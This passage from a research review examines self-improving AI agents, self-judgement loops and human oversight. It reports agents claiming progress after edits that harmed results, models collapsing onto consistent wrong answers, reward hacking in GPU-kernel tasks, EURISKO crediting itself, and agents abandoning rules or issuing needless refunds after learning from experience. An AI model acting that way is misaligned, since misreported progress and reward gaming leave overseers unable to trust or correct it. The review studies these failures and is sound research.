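The meaning of the steps still mattered somewhat. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the reasoning in a larger share of examples, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They suggest that models benefit from consistent reasoning, whether or not it is correct. The extra computation from writing more text doesn't explain why swapped reasoning did better than correct reasoning.

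The maze results don't show that an agent can learn from nonsense after a failure. Those models were given the whole maze and had half a million correct paths to learn from. An agent's reflection on a failed attempt is meant to give the next attempt something from the first that it would otherwise lack. In *SRPO*'s test, reflections from unrelated problems barely helped, and the partly invented reasons in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' shopping test seem to have made the model worse.

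The maze results mean that a higher score after training on explanations is not evidence that the explanations are true. Researchers have to check separately whether they are, as Stammer and colleagues did.

Swapping explanations would also be a good test of Light and colleagues' method of training a model only on its own explanations. Each failed attempt would get an explanation of a different failure, with the same length and style. If the score still rose as much, the model would have gained nothing from knowing why that attempt had failed. Light and colleagues have evidence that content matters, but it concerns advice about what to do next, which a model could follow without knowing why it had acted as it did before.

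## What happens over many rounds when the agent is its own judge?

When an agent judges its own work over many rounds, one wrong verdict can make later verdicts wrong too, because the agent builds on whatever it has accepted and judges the next change against it.

Suppose the coding agent has saved its note that date intervals include both ends, and now works on the hotel bookings. A guest who arrives on Monday and leaves on Thursday should pay for three nights, and the existing function correctly returns three. The agent checks the function against its note, decides that it is wrong, and changes it to return four. It then writes a test that expects four. When it later rewrites the billing code and happens to get the answer right, the test fails, so the agent changes the new code to pass the test and the guest is overcharged again. This time the agent correctly followed its test, but its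 earlier mistake had made the test wrong.

EURISKO, an early self-improving program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981, invented rules for solving problems and rated how useful each one had been. One rule got a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI.

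### Why the same critic can help at first and do harm later

A loop can start to do harm even if its critic never gets worse. Let $p$ be the share of proposed changes that are improvements, $a$ the share of improvements that the critic accepts, and $b$ the share of harmful changes that it accepts. If each improvement adds one point and each harmful change costs one, the expected gain per round is:

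$$pa - (1-p)b$$

Suppose a critic accepts 90% of improvements and 30% of harmful changes. Early on, when perhaps 60% of proposals are improvements, the agent gains an average of $0.54 - 0.12 = 0.42$ points per round. Once it has made the obvious improvements, perhaps only 10% of its proposals help, and it loses an average of $0.27 - 0.09 = 0.18$ points per round. With this critic, the agent gets worse on average when fewer than 25% of its proposals are improvements.

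The agent's own records wouldn't show the reversal, because it would count every change it accepted as progress. It would accept 66% of its proposals in the early phase and 36% in the later one. A stricter critic would delay the reversal. If the critic accepted only 5% of harmful changes, the agent would keep improving until the share of helpful proposals fell to about 5%.

### An agent that claimed progress every time

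Park and Choi (2026) measured this kind of decline in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* Their agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator supplied the true number of signups, based on whether the page had a clear signup button, the page's size, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. The simulator used the same random numbers for each version of the site, so luck couldn't make a change look better or worse. It ran on a network the agent couldn't reach, which the researchers checked before every run.

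After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep it, and the system undid the edits it rejected. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- The agent's own report. The system kept any edit that the agent had actually made and given reasons for.
- A stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could reduce signups.
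- The simulator. It accepted an edit only if signups rose.

Each evaluator controlled three runs of six edits. Park and Choi measured bias as the share of accepted edits that did not increase signups, which they call the progress-mirage rate. The site began with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Edits accepted, out of 18 | Progress-mirage rate | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
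| The agent's own report | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after each of the 54 edits, but 30 of them brought none. In one run that relied on its reports, signups rose from 33 to 104 over the first three edits, as the agent removed steps and rewrote a dull page. It then added praise from users, an email box and a testimonial, all of which standard marketing advice recommends, and signups fell to 91.

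The stronger model accepted five of the eight real improvements and four of the ten harmful edits. That is better than accepting everything, but with so few edits the difference could easily be chance. The model approved a redesigned page as clean and easy to use, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites because of suspected broken links, though they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

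Park and Choi argue that the stronger model lacked information rather than ability. It could detect that a page had grown, but not how much this would put visitors off. A second task supports their argument. The agent had to meet five written requirements, such as exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text, which the evaluator could check by reading the files. On this task, the stronger model accepted no useless edits. The agent's own reports still had a progress-mirage rate of 50%, even though the agent had access to the requirements.

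They also tested the agent without the simulator's figures, telling it only whether each edit had succeeded. It finished with an average of 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when it saw the figures. The main benefit apparently came from blocking bad edits.

This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on how the simulator weights each feature. The simulator's 0% rate follows from the rule for accepting edits, so it isn't a finding. Park and Choi also changed their measure after registering it. The original counted only edits that left signups exactly the same, and all three evaluators would have scored zero on it, because every useless edit they accepted in the main task was harmful. The new measure makes more sense, but changing it after registration weakens the test.

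The simulator was an imperfect judge too. It counted removing an email verification step as an improvement, while the stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified signups. A business might well reject it too, but the study recorded the stronger model's verdict as an error.

The idea for the experiment came from a real website, where an agent had worked for six weeks and judged its own cycles by whether they produced new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, signups and payments were zero or flat.

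Pan and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar with essays. As a model kept revising an essay, a model judge's scores rose while the quality stagnated or fell. Newer results, which Park and Choi review, depend on what the judge can see. Advani (2026) tried five judges with five prompts each, and no combination reliably detected when agents had declared success after failing. But in programming tasks, where cheating is usually visible in the code, *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, 2025) found that a model judge was very good at detecting it and that hidden tests added little.

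### When agreement becomes the reward

The website agent's weights stayed fixed. If a model trains on its own verdicts, the judge changes along with the agent. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It answered each problem 32 times, and the most common answer, $\hat{a}$, stood in for the correct one. Each response $y$ then earned this reward:

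$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is } \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 20 responses give the answer 12 and the rest disagree with one another, those 20 earn the reward, whether or not 12 is correct. The reward does not depend on the reasoning in the responses.

At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it kept pace at first, but accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on the correct answers kept improving it slowly.

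After its accuracy collapsed, the model answered nearly every problem with almost random text followed by the same final answer. This maximized the reward because all 32 responses agreed. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only the model's own measure of success would have thought the model was improving.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. This is the sharpening that Huang, Block and colleagues described, and it explains how a model can become certain of a wrong answer to one problem. It does not fully explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, when problems are hard, a model can learn to be consistent more easily than it can learn to solve them.

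Some methods reward the model's confidence instead of agreement between its answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the two kinds of reward fail differently. When majority voting rewarded agreement, the model mostly kept its orderly reasoning but gave a consistent, wrong final answer, and its scores on programming and general knowledge barely changed. When confidence was rewarded, the model's output narrowed to a very small set of tokens, which also affected other tasks.

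Other models collapsed too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), all but one of the models failed in some way during long training on these rewards. The exception, a small model specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under majority voting on mathematics problems but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was confidence.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers; 1% of the DAPO dataset was enough. The second was to train on the original model's majority answers instead of updating them as the model changed. This made training much more stable and worked about as well. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how often the model's answers agreed.

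Only the first of these needs correct answers during training. The researchers still needed them to find out that the other two had worked.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Surprisingly, majority voting works even when many of the majorities are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at a whole training step, which combines the weight changes from many problems (256 in the main experiment). A problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the step's effect on the model's answer to that problem. Wrong votes therefore matter mainly if they push the weights in the same direction as one another.

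If $B$ errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is about $\sqrt{B}$ times the size of one error, compared with $B$ times if they all point the same way. For 100 wrong votes, that is about 10 times the size of one error when the directions are unrelated and 100 times when they are the same. Useful changes share a direction, because learning to solve one problem tends to help with others, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that point in unrelated directions.

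Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards. If each reward has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, the expected change to the weights keeps its direction but shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its size. With 30% of rewards reversed at random, it would be 40% as large. They found that the direction did survive random reversals, but was lost when they reversed the same share of rewards by a single rule based on response length.

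In one training batch, the most common answer was wrong for 76 problems. The combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. The model already held the relevant information and the other problems helped draw it out, so this doesn't break the data processing inequality.

Giving the same answer to every problem is an extreme case of a shared error, so it wouldn't cancel out. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, training on the correct answers produced better final results even without a collapse.

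The same reasoning should apply to an agent that trains on its own explanations, though the paper doesn't test this. The agent's errors may largely cancel if it blames the wrong line of code in one task and the wrong file in another, but they will add up if it always blames the wording of the request.

### A model that trained itself for two cycles

The most favourable evidence for self-judgement on open-ended work comes from Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. Their method, MASS, uses one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the work, judge it and improve the way it is organised:

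1. The model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself. The plan gives each copy a role and specifies what it must report back.
2. The team carries out a research task, such as testing a trading strategy, and produces code and a report.
3. The model compares the result with the best one so far, gives its reasons, and uses them to revise the plan.
4. After several revisions, the team carries out the best plan 18 times. The model ranks the results and trains on the records of the top 15, with the plan removed from the original request.

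The retrained model then repeats the process. Lee and colleagues ran two cycles, the first on eight training tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Nobody supplied correct answers. The reasons in step 3 are a form of self-explanation, though they concern the quality of the work more than the decisions behind it.

After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher on four research benchmarks. The scores themselves came from outside the loop:

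| Benchmark | What judged the work | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | A program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench | A program | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| MLR-Bench, out of 10 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software tests | 62.6% | 61.1% |

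The last two are programming benchmarks and aren't among the four with the headline gains. Scores on both fell slightly.

Performance per token can improve because the score rises or because the model writes less. On DSBench, the score rose by only 2%, so a ratio of at least 1.2 means the model used at least 15% fewer tokens. A model that scores 55 points with 30,000 tokens has 1.8 times the performance per token of one that scores 60 with 60,000, even though the second model does better work. Using fewer tokens saves money, but it isn't evidence that a model can do something it couldn't before.

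The two largest relative gains came from the model finishing its work more often. On MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores zero, the original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the retrained one delivered 50, but the average score of a delivered paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, delivered reports rose from 60 to 91 out of 120, and their average score fell from 0.105 to 0.088. The quality of the work may not have declined, since the additional papers and reports could be on harder tasks. But these results don't show that the model improved at research in any way other than completing it more often.

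Lee and colleagues' evidence about the judge is more encouraging. The model agreed 73% of the time with the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at first, and 93% of the time after two cycles, although it had trained only on records of doing the tasks. Using GPT-5.5 as the judge sped up the search for good plans less than using it both to judge and to revise them. So in this experiment, self-judgement improved over time and wasn't the main bottleneck. However, the outside models could share some of the model's biases, and agreement with them wouldn't reveal that.

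There is also some evidence that the model became better at improving. The original model carried out its own plans and the once-trained model's plans on 12 tasks, eight of which the once-trained model had trained on. Outside judges preferred the results of the once-trained model's plans in 64% of comparisons. On three tasks outside the training data, the judges preferred the twice-trained model's work to the original's 69.9% of the time, up from 53.9% for the once-trained model.

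The model partly learned to work as a team without being told. After two cycles it delegated work in 87 of 110 runs, compared with one of 110 originally. When Lee and colleagues told both the original and the once-trained model to organise a team, the once-trained model won only 53.5% of the time, down from 62.4% without the instruction. A sentence in the prompt could therefore have produced much of the first cycle's gain. But delegation can't explain the MLR-Bench results, because none of the models delegated there.

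Two cycles are too few to rule out a later decline. Shafayat and colleagues' model also improved for hundreds of steps before it collapsed.

An agent might also learn to judge itself on tasks with outside feedback, then use that skill elsewhere. In *AREX-2*, Liu (2026) trained an agent on long records of repeated improvement in machine learning and programming, where a program can check each result. The agent also did well at web research, scoring 84.0 on BrowseComp, and kept improving with more rounds.

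### Hidden tests outside the loop

AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco, does not let the agent make the final judgement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, an agent repeatedly improves a program, such as one that trains a model, and sees a public score for each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one version, which the system scores on hidden data. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the rewritten agent's average hidden score is the best so far. Every version of the agent gets the same budget, so none can win by using a larger one.

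In eight days without human involvement, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778 with no change to the underlying models. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Choosing the highest of many scores tends to pick out lucky ones, even when the tests are hidden, as happened with Shalev and colleagues' instructions. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting benchmark unlike any of the selection tasks.

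Errors can still compound in this loop. If a version gets a lucky score, the outer agent edits that version next, and later versions have to beat its inflated score. But much of this error is random, so more test runs would reduce it, whereas asking a biased judge again would mostly reproduce the bias.

AIDE² is good evidence that an agent's code can improve without a person in the loop, but it provides little evidence about whether explanation helps. The accepted rewrites gave the agent a better way to choose between approaches and a shorter summary of its history. When at least 15% of its attempts had bugs, the agent also saw up to three recurring raw error messages, with no explanation of their causes. The outer agent did examine earlier results before proposing a rewrite, and may have worked out why some versions failed, but no experiment tested the system without that step.

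The main run also didn't test whether the improved agent was better at improving agents, because the engineers' agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues later had an improved agent do the rewriting for three runs and compared these with three runs by the engineers' agent. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and they call the result inconclusive. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that nobody has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

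### Can an agent's conduct improve as well?

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Their agents wrote fast programs for graphics processors and timed each one in isolation. The researchers then used the programs to train real neural networks and checked whether the speedup held up. The original agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%), and the engineers' agent in 39%.

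The loop had never selected for this. One accepted rewrite included a statement that the agent would be scored on hidden data and an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise. This may have helped, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause. With 38 cases, the size of the fall is also uncertain.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model respond to harmful requests, criticise each response against a written principle, and rewrite it. They trained the model on the rewritten responses. The model then compared pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices became the reward for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles and still judged which responses were helpful, but they didn't label which ones were harmful.

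The method made the model less harmful without making it as evasive as earlier models. However, the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their responses without one. The principles and the practice of revising apparently mattered more than the criticisms. Too much training also led the model to add the same stock reassurances to most of its responses to harmful requests. This was a milder version of what happened to Shafayat and colleagues' model, which gave the same answer to every problem.

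Developers still use written principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) trains reasoning models to recall safety policies and reason about them before they answer. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude gives reasons for its principles, and Claude uses it to write and rank training examples. A written standard stays the same from one round to the next, although a model's interpretation of it can drift.

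An agent's behavior can also get worse as it learns. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents that made and reused their own tools introduced security flaws. Even agents built on leading models were affected. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han and colleagues, 2025) found that models that at first followed their rules could abandon them after learning from experience that breaking them brought better results. When several agents learned together, successful violations spread among them.

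Outside feedback doesn't necessarily prevent this. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent whose memory links refunds with high ratings, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. The ratings come from outside the agent, but they don't measure what the refunds cost the business.

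## What does a person in the loop add?

A manager could have stopped the customer service agent's needless refunds by setting a different goal from the start, such as resolving complaints at a reasonable cost, or by labelling past refund requests as justified or not. Later, when the agent explained that refunds had made customers happy, the manager could have pointed out that a quick reply would have been enough. They could also have checked the agent's results against the company's accounts, or read its notes before it saved them and deleted the one about refunds.

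The main ways a person can take part in an agent's work are setting the goal, supplying labels or tests, correcting an explanation, judging the result and approving a change. Most of the autonomous systems described so far removed people only from the last three. Even Lee and colleagues' model, which judged its own work, trained on tasks the researchers had chosen.

A person is most useful when they know something that isn't in the agent's weights, its context or its feedback.

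### Right for the wrong reasons

A person may know, for example, that an agent reached the right answer for a bad reason. Feedback on results can't reveal this, because the result was fine. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a way to use this knowledge, which they call explanatory interactive learning:

1. The model picks an unlabelled example that it could learn a lot from.
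2. It predicts the label, and a separate program explains the prediction. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which makes many variations of the example, observes how the predictions change, and gives each word or part of the image a weight.
3. A person checks the prediction and the explanation.
4. The system turns any correction into new training data and retrains the model.

If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label and can ignore the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on irrelevant parts of the example, the person marks those parts. The system then makes copies of the example, keeping the label but randomising or replacing a marked part in each copy. With three copies per marked part, marking two parts produces six new training examples. A model that relied on those parts will tend to get the copies wrong, so training on them pushes it to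 use something else.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tested this on pictures of clothing with misleading pixels, similar to the corner squares in DecoyMNIST. Without corrections, the network was right on 97% of the training images but only 48% of the test images. Adding one corrected copy per training image raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, with no further gain from five.

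They also tried putting the correction directly into the training loss. In simplified form, for one image, the loss is:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{d} \left( A_d \, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_d} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2 + L_{\text{weights}}$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$ measures wrong predictions, and $L_{\text{weights}}$ discourages large weights. In the middle term, $A_d$ is 1 if the person marked region $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $h_d$ is the network's signal for that region, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The derivative measures how much the region affects the output, so the middle term penalizes the network for using a marked region. This version also reached 85%.

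Stammer and colleagues' self-explaining network also improved on DecoyMNIST without anyone correcting it, but it is easier to see why human corrections worked. The misleading pixels matched the label throughout training, and the person supplied a fact that the training images didn't show, which was that the pixels would later stop matching.

However, the "person" was a simulation that gave complete and correct feedback on every training image. The standard version of this dataset has 60,000 training images, so a real person spending ten seconds on each would need about 167 hours. They could save most of that time by stating once that the misleading pixels never matter.

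Schramowski and colleagues found a more realistic case in images of sugar beet leaves. A network told healthy leaves from those infected with a fungus with 99% accuracy, but its explanations showed that it was using the gel under the leaves. Training it to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on similar images to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the image's average colour, the original network fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%. An agent that judged itself by its usual test would have rejected the correction because it lowered the score.

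As with self-explanation, the method can correct only what the explanation shows, so a map of important pixels wouldn't help a person tell whether the model relied on colour or shape. Explanations from a barely trained model can be arbitrarily bad, so Teso and Kersting suggest waiting a few rounds before showing them to anyone.

### Guidance written by people and by agents

Experts can also write down what they know before the agent starts. Many agents now get this knowledge as a skill, a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that the agent opens when it seems useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity, with a program checking every result. Human-curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

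For three of the agents, they also tried skills that the agent had written itself. One session wrote the skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted it:

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

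The agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with none, but bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skills. In another case, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill before it had produced an answer. Some skills also presented errors as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the agent's estimate of an object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, while the curated skill included a warning against this assumption.

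The figures probably overstate how much curated skills help in ordinary work, because reviewers rejected candidate tasks that skills didn't make easier. "Curated" means that people vetted the skills, though they may not have written every word.

The effects were much smaller in real software projects. Many projects now include a file, often named AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how to work on them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had committed such a file. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while files written by a model lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of file was significant ($p = 0.038$), but this was one of four comparisons, so the evidence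 is weak. Both kinds also made the agents take more steps, and the model-written files raised costs by more than 20%.

A follow-up, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no benefit from such files. The agents in that study already knew enough about the project but couldn't write the required code, so more guidance about the project couldn't help them much.

### What agents delete from expert advice

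*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about which parts of human guidance matter. Six models were given skills written by experts and asked to find problems and improve the text 30 times in a row, with no tasks to try and no feedback. On SkillsBench, the average success rate fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and 14.6 after the thirtieth.

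To find out what had gone missing, the researchers had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as steps or commands, and checked whether each item appeared in any of the ten. After 30 rewrites, the models had mostly kept what they would have written anyway, with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten surviving, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

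Finally, they put the lost items back:

| Skills | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With lost items restored that the model also wrote at least once | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| With lost items restored that only the expert wrote | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With all lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

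On LogicBench, which tests logical reasoning, and MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, the rewritten skills were no better on average than having no skill. On all three benchmarks, restoring the items that only the expert had written recovered more of the loss than restoring the other items.

We would expect this from the data processing inequality, since a model with no new information can't replace what it deletes. Thirty blind rewrites are an artificial test, but the loss after a single rewrite matters for any agent that rewrites its own notes. Guo and colleagues also found an easy way to use the same comparison. They left the expert's text unchanged, marked the items that only the expert had written, and told the agent to follow them closely. Success on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points on average.

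### When agents can test their own guidance

Agents write much better guidance when they can try it out. *SkillEvolver* (2026) describes a system that writes a skill, uses it, and revises it. After one revision, its skills beat the curated ones on 24 of 83 tasks, tied on 38 and lost on 21. The curated skills tended to win on tasks with an unusual specialist convention.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, went further. Their agent reads the record of a failed attempt, diagnoses what went wrong, revises the skill, and tries again, and a separate reviewer can reject the revision. This is self-explanation with outside feedback, since a program scores the attempts. These are the results with the model GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks:

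| Skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent in one go | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The curated skills still led in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). Skill∞ led in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%), software and media. Some categories are small, with seven tasks in cybersecurity and five in mathematics. The comparison also favoured the agent, because it could revise its skills after seeing how well they worked. An expert who saw the same kind of results might have improved the curated skills too.

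*VeriHarness* (2026) reports a similar result for skills that tell a model how to check finished work. A library the model built from graded failures did better than one written by people. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, concludes that libraries with a stronger check on new entries usually do better than those that include whatever the agent proposes.

It's less clear that newer models are closing the gap without feedback. Curated skills beat the agents' own by 26 to 36 points in Li and colleagues' test and by only 13.5 in Tao and colleagues' later one, but much of the earlier gap came from agents that never opened their skills. In an earlier edition of SkillsBench, agents scored only 1.3 points lower with self-written skills than with none, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different editions aren't directly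 comparable, because the tasks changed.

Other comparisons don't show a simple trend toward better results with newer or stronger models. All six models that Guo and colleagues tested, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost at least 10 points after 30 rewrites. Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by stronger models helped weaker agents on one benchmark and hurt them on another. SkillEvolver originally beat the curated skills by more than ten points, but it finished two points behind them with GPT-6 Luna. These studies mostly used cheaper models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The evidence so far suggests that being able to test the advice matters more than having a newer model write it.

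### Who decides how the agent learns?

People usually also design the procedure by which an agent improves. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents will have to take over part of this job. They describe what it involves in terms of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking and learning, which has three components:

- Knowledge of one's own abilities, the task and the available ways to learn. An athlete starting a new sport might know that she has good endurance but poor agility.
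- Planning what to learn and how, such as starting with basic drills.
- Evaluation of whether the plan is working. If practising alone has stopped helping, she might look for a coach.

Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent manages its own learning and extrinsic when a fixed, human-designed procedure manages it. STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, is mostly extrinsic because its designers chose the problems, the training method and the measure of success, and the model can't change any of them.

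Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed procedures to fail when the tasks or the agent's abilities change. A method that depends on answer keys works for arithmetic but not for learning fine motor skills, so people have to design another. A change in abilities can also cause failure. For example, a model may become so much better at producing answers that it can no longer judge them well enough to keep improving.

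They suggest that people and the agent share control of the agent's learning. An agent in full control might get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift away from what people want, while constant human control would slow it down. People could set goals and limits and let the agent manage its own learning within them, or they could hand over control gradually as the agent proves trustworthy.

Their evidence is a handful of case studies. In one, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and chooses its own next task, outperformed versions with a fixed curriculum, including one designed by experts. They acknowledge that the general claim needs systematic testing.

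Tao and colleagues later tested this more directly by letting the agent revise Skill∞'s instructions for improving skills, which are themselves a skill. One revision set a stricter standard of evidence, under which a problem counted as fixed only if a new attempt made progress on it, not merely because the skill mentioned it. The agent solved 55.9% of tasks with the original instructions and 60.7% with its revised ones. Scores rose by 24 points in mathematics but fell by about three in cybersecurity and natural science, and by more than five on industrial tasks.

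The researchers also let the agent change how it learned, but not the scoring that defined success. Liu and van der Schaar propose a similar division of labour.

### Deciding what counts as success

Sometimes the missing information is what people want, and a program can't measure that until someone has defined it. Jonker and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, designed reflective hybrid intelligence for such cases. A person and a machine reflect on a value together, going back and forth between general moral principles, judgements about particular cases, and background theories about people and society. If these conflict, the person and machine adjust them until they fit together, a state the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

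Their example is an imaginary program that helps someone negotiate fairly. It first asks the user whether "fairly" should mean that each side benefits in proportion to what it put in, that both benefit equally, or that the side in greater need gets more. The user chooses need, because the other party is worse off. The program later tells the user that the other party has rejected an offer that clearly favoured them. The user asks why and learns that the other party will accept only an equal deal. The user realises that the generous offer has hurt their pride, and adds paid work that the other party can do in return. This makes the deal equal while still meeting the other party's need.

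Both the pattern the program found in the bids and the user's understanding of pride were needed. But this is a thought experiment, and Jonker and colleagues don't test whether such a program would lead to fairer deals.

### Showing a person what the machine expects

A person can help only if they understand what the machine is doing. Kearney and colleagues review several experiments in which a machine shared its predictions with a human partner. In one, a person and a learning system jointly controlled a bionic limb. Participants in earlier studies of this kind had distrusted systems whose predictions they couldn't see. When the system displayed its raw predictions, people could understand them and time their own actions to fit.

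In another experiment, vibrations that signalled a likely impact helped people position a robotic third arm more precisely. In a virtual-reality game about gathering objects, people did better when sounds indicated the machine's prediction of each object's value.

Kearney and colleagues give no effect sizes. These experiments also test explanation to others rather than self-improvement. The predictions helped because a person acted on them, and the studies didn't examine whether the machine learned faster as a result. The results do suggest that the signals an agent uses for introspection can also help a person who has to judge or approve its work, even when the signals aren't put into words.

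### The case against relying on people

People are slow compared with agents. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of its code in eight days. One person spending a working day reviewing each would have needed about 20 weeks. Human guidance also takes a lot of work to produce. To get 87 tasks with good skills, Li and colleagues started with 400 submissions from 142 contributors, and people spent at least half an hour reviewing each one that passed the automatic checks.

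Reviewing is also tedious when problems are rare. If one change in 200 is harmful and each review takes 15 minutes, a reviewer who misses nothing spends 50 hours for every harmful change caught, and real reviewers would miss some. Jonker and colleagues warn that people who seldom have to step in become distracted or lose motivation, and that no one can keep up with a program that checks thousands of financial records a second.

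Experts' advice can be wrong or unhelpful too. Curated skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, often because they prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Short and medium-length skills raised success by about 20 points, while the most exhaustive ones raised it by only 0.7.

The most serious problem arises when an agent's work becomes too hard for experts to judge. A reviewer who can't follow the proposals may approve sound and flawed ones at the same rate, which adds delay and false confidence without making the approved proposals any better. Such a reviewer could help more at the start, by choosing the goal or requiring results that a program can check. Liu and van der Schaar argue that oversight will have to develop along with agents' abilities, but they don't say how.

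### What laboratories still leave to people

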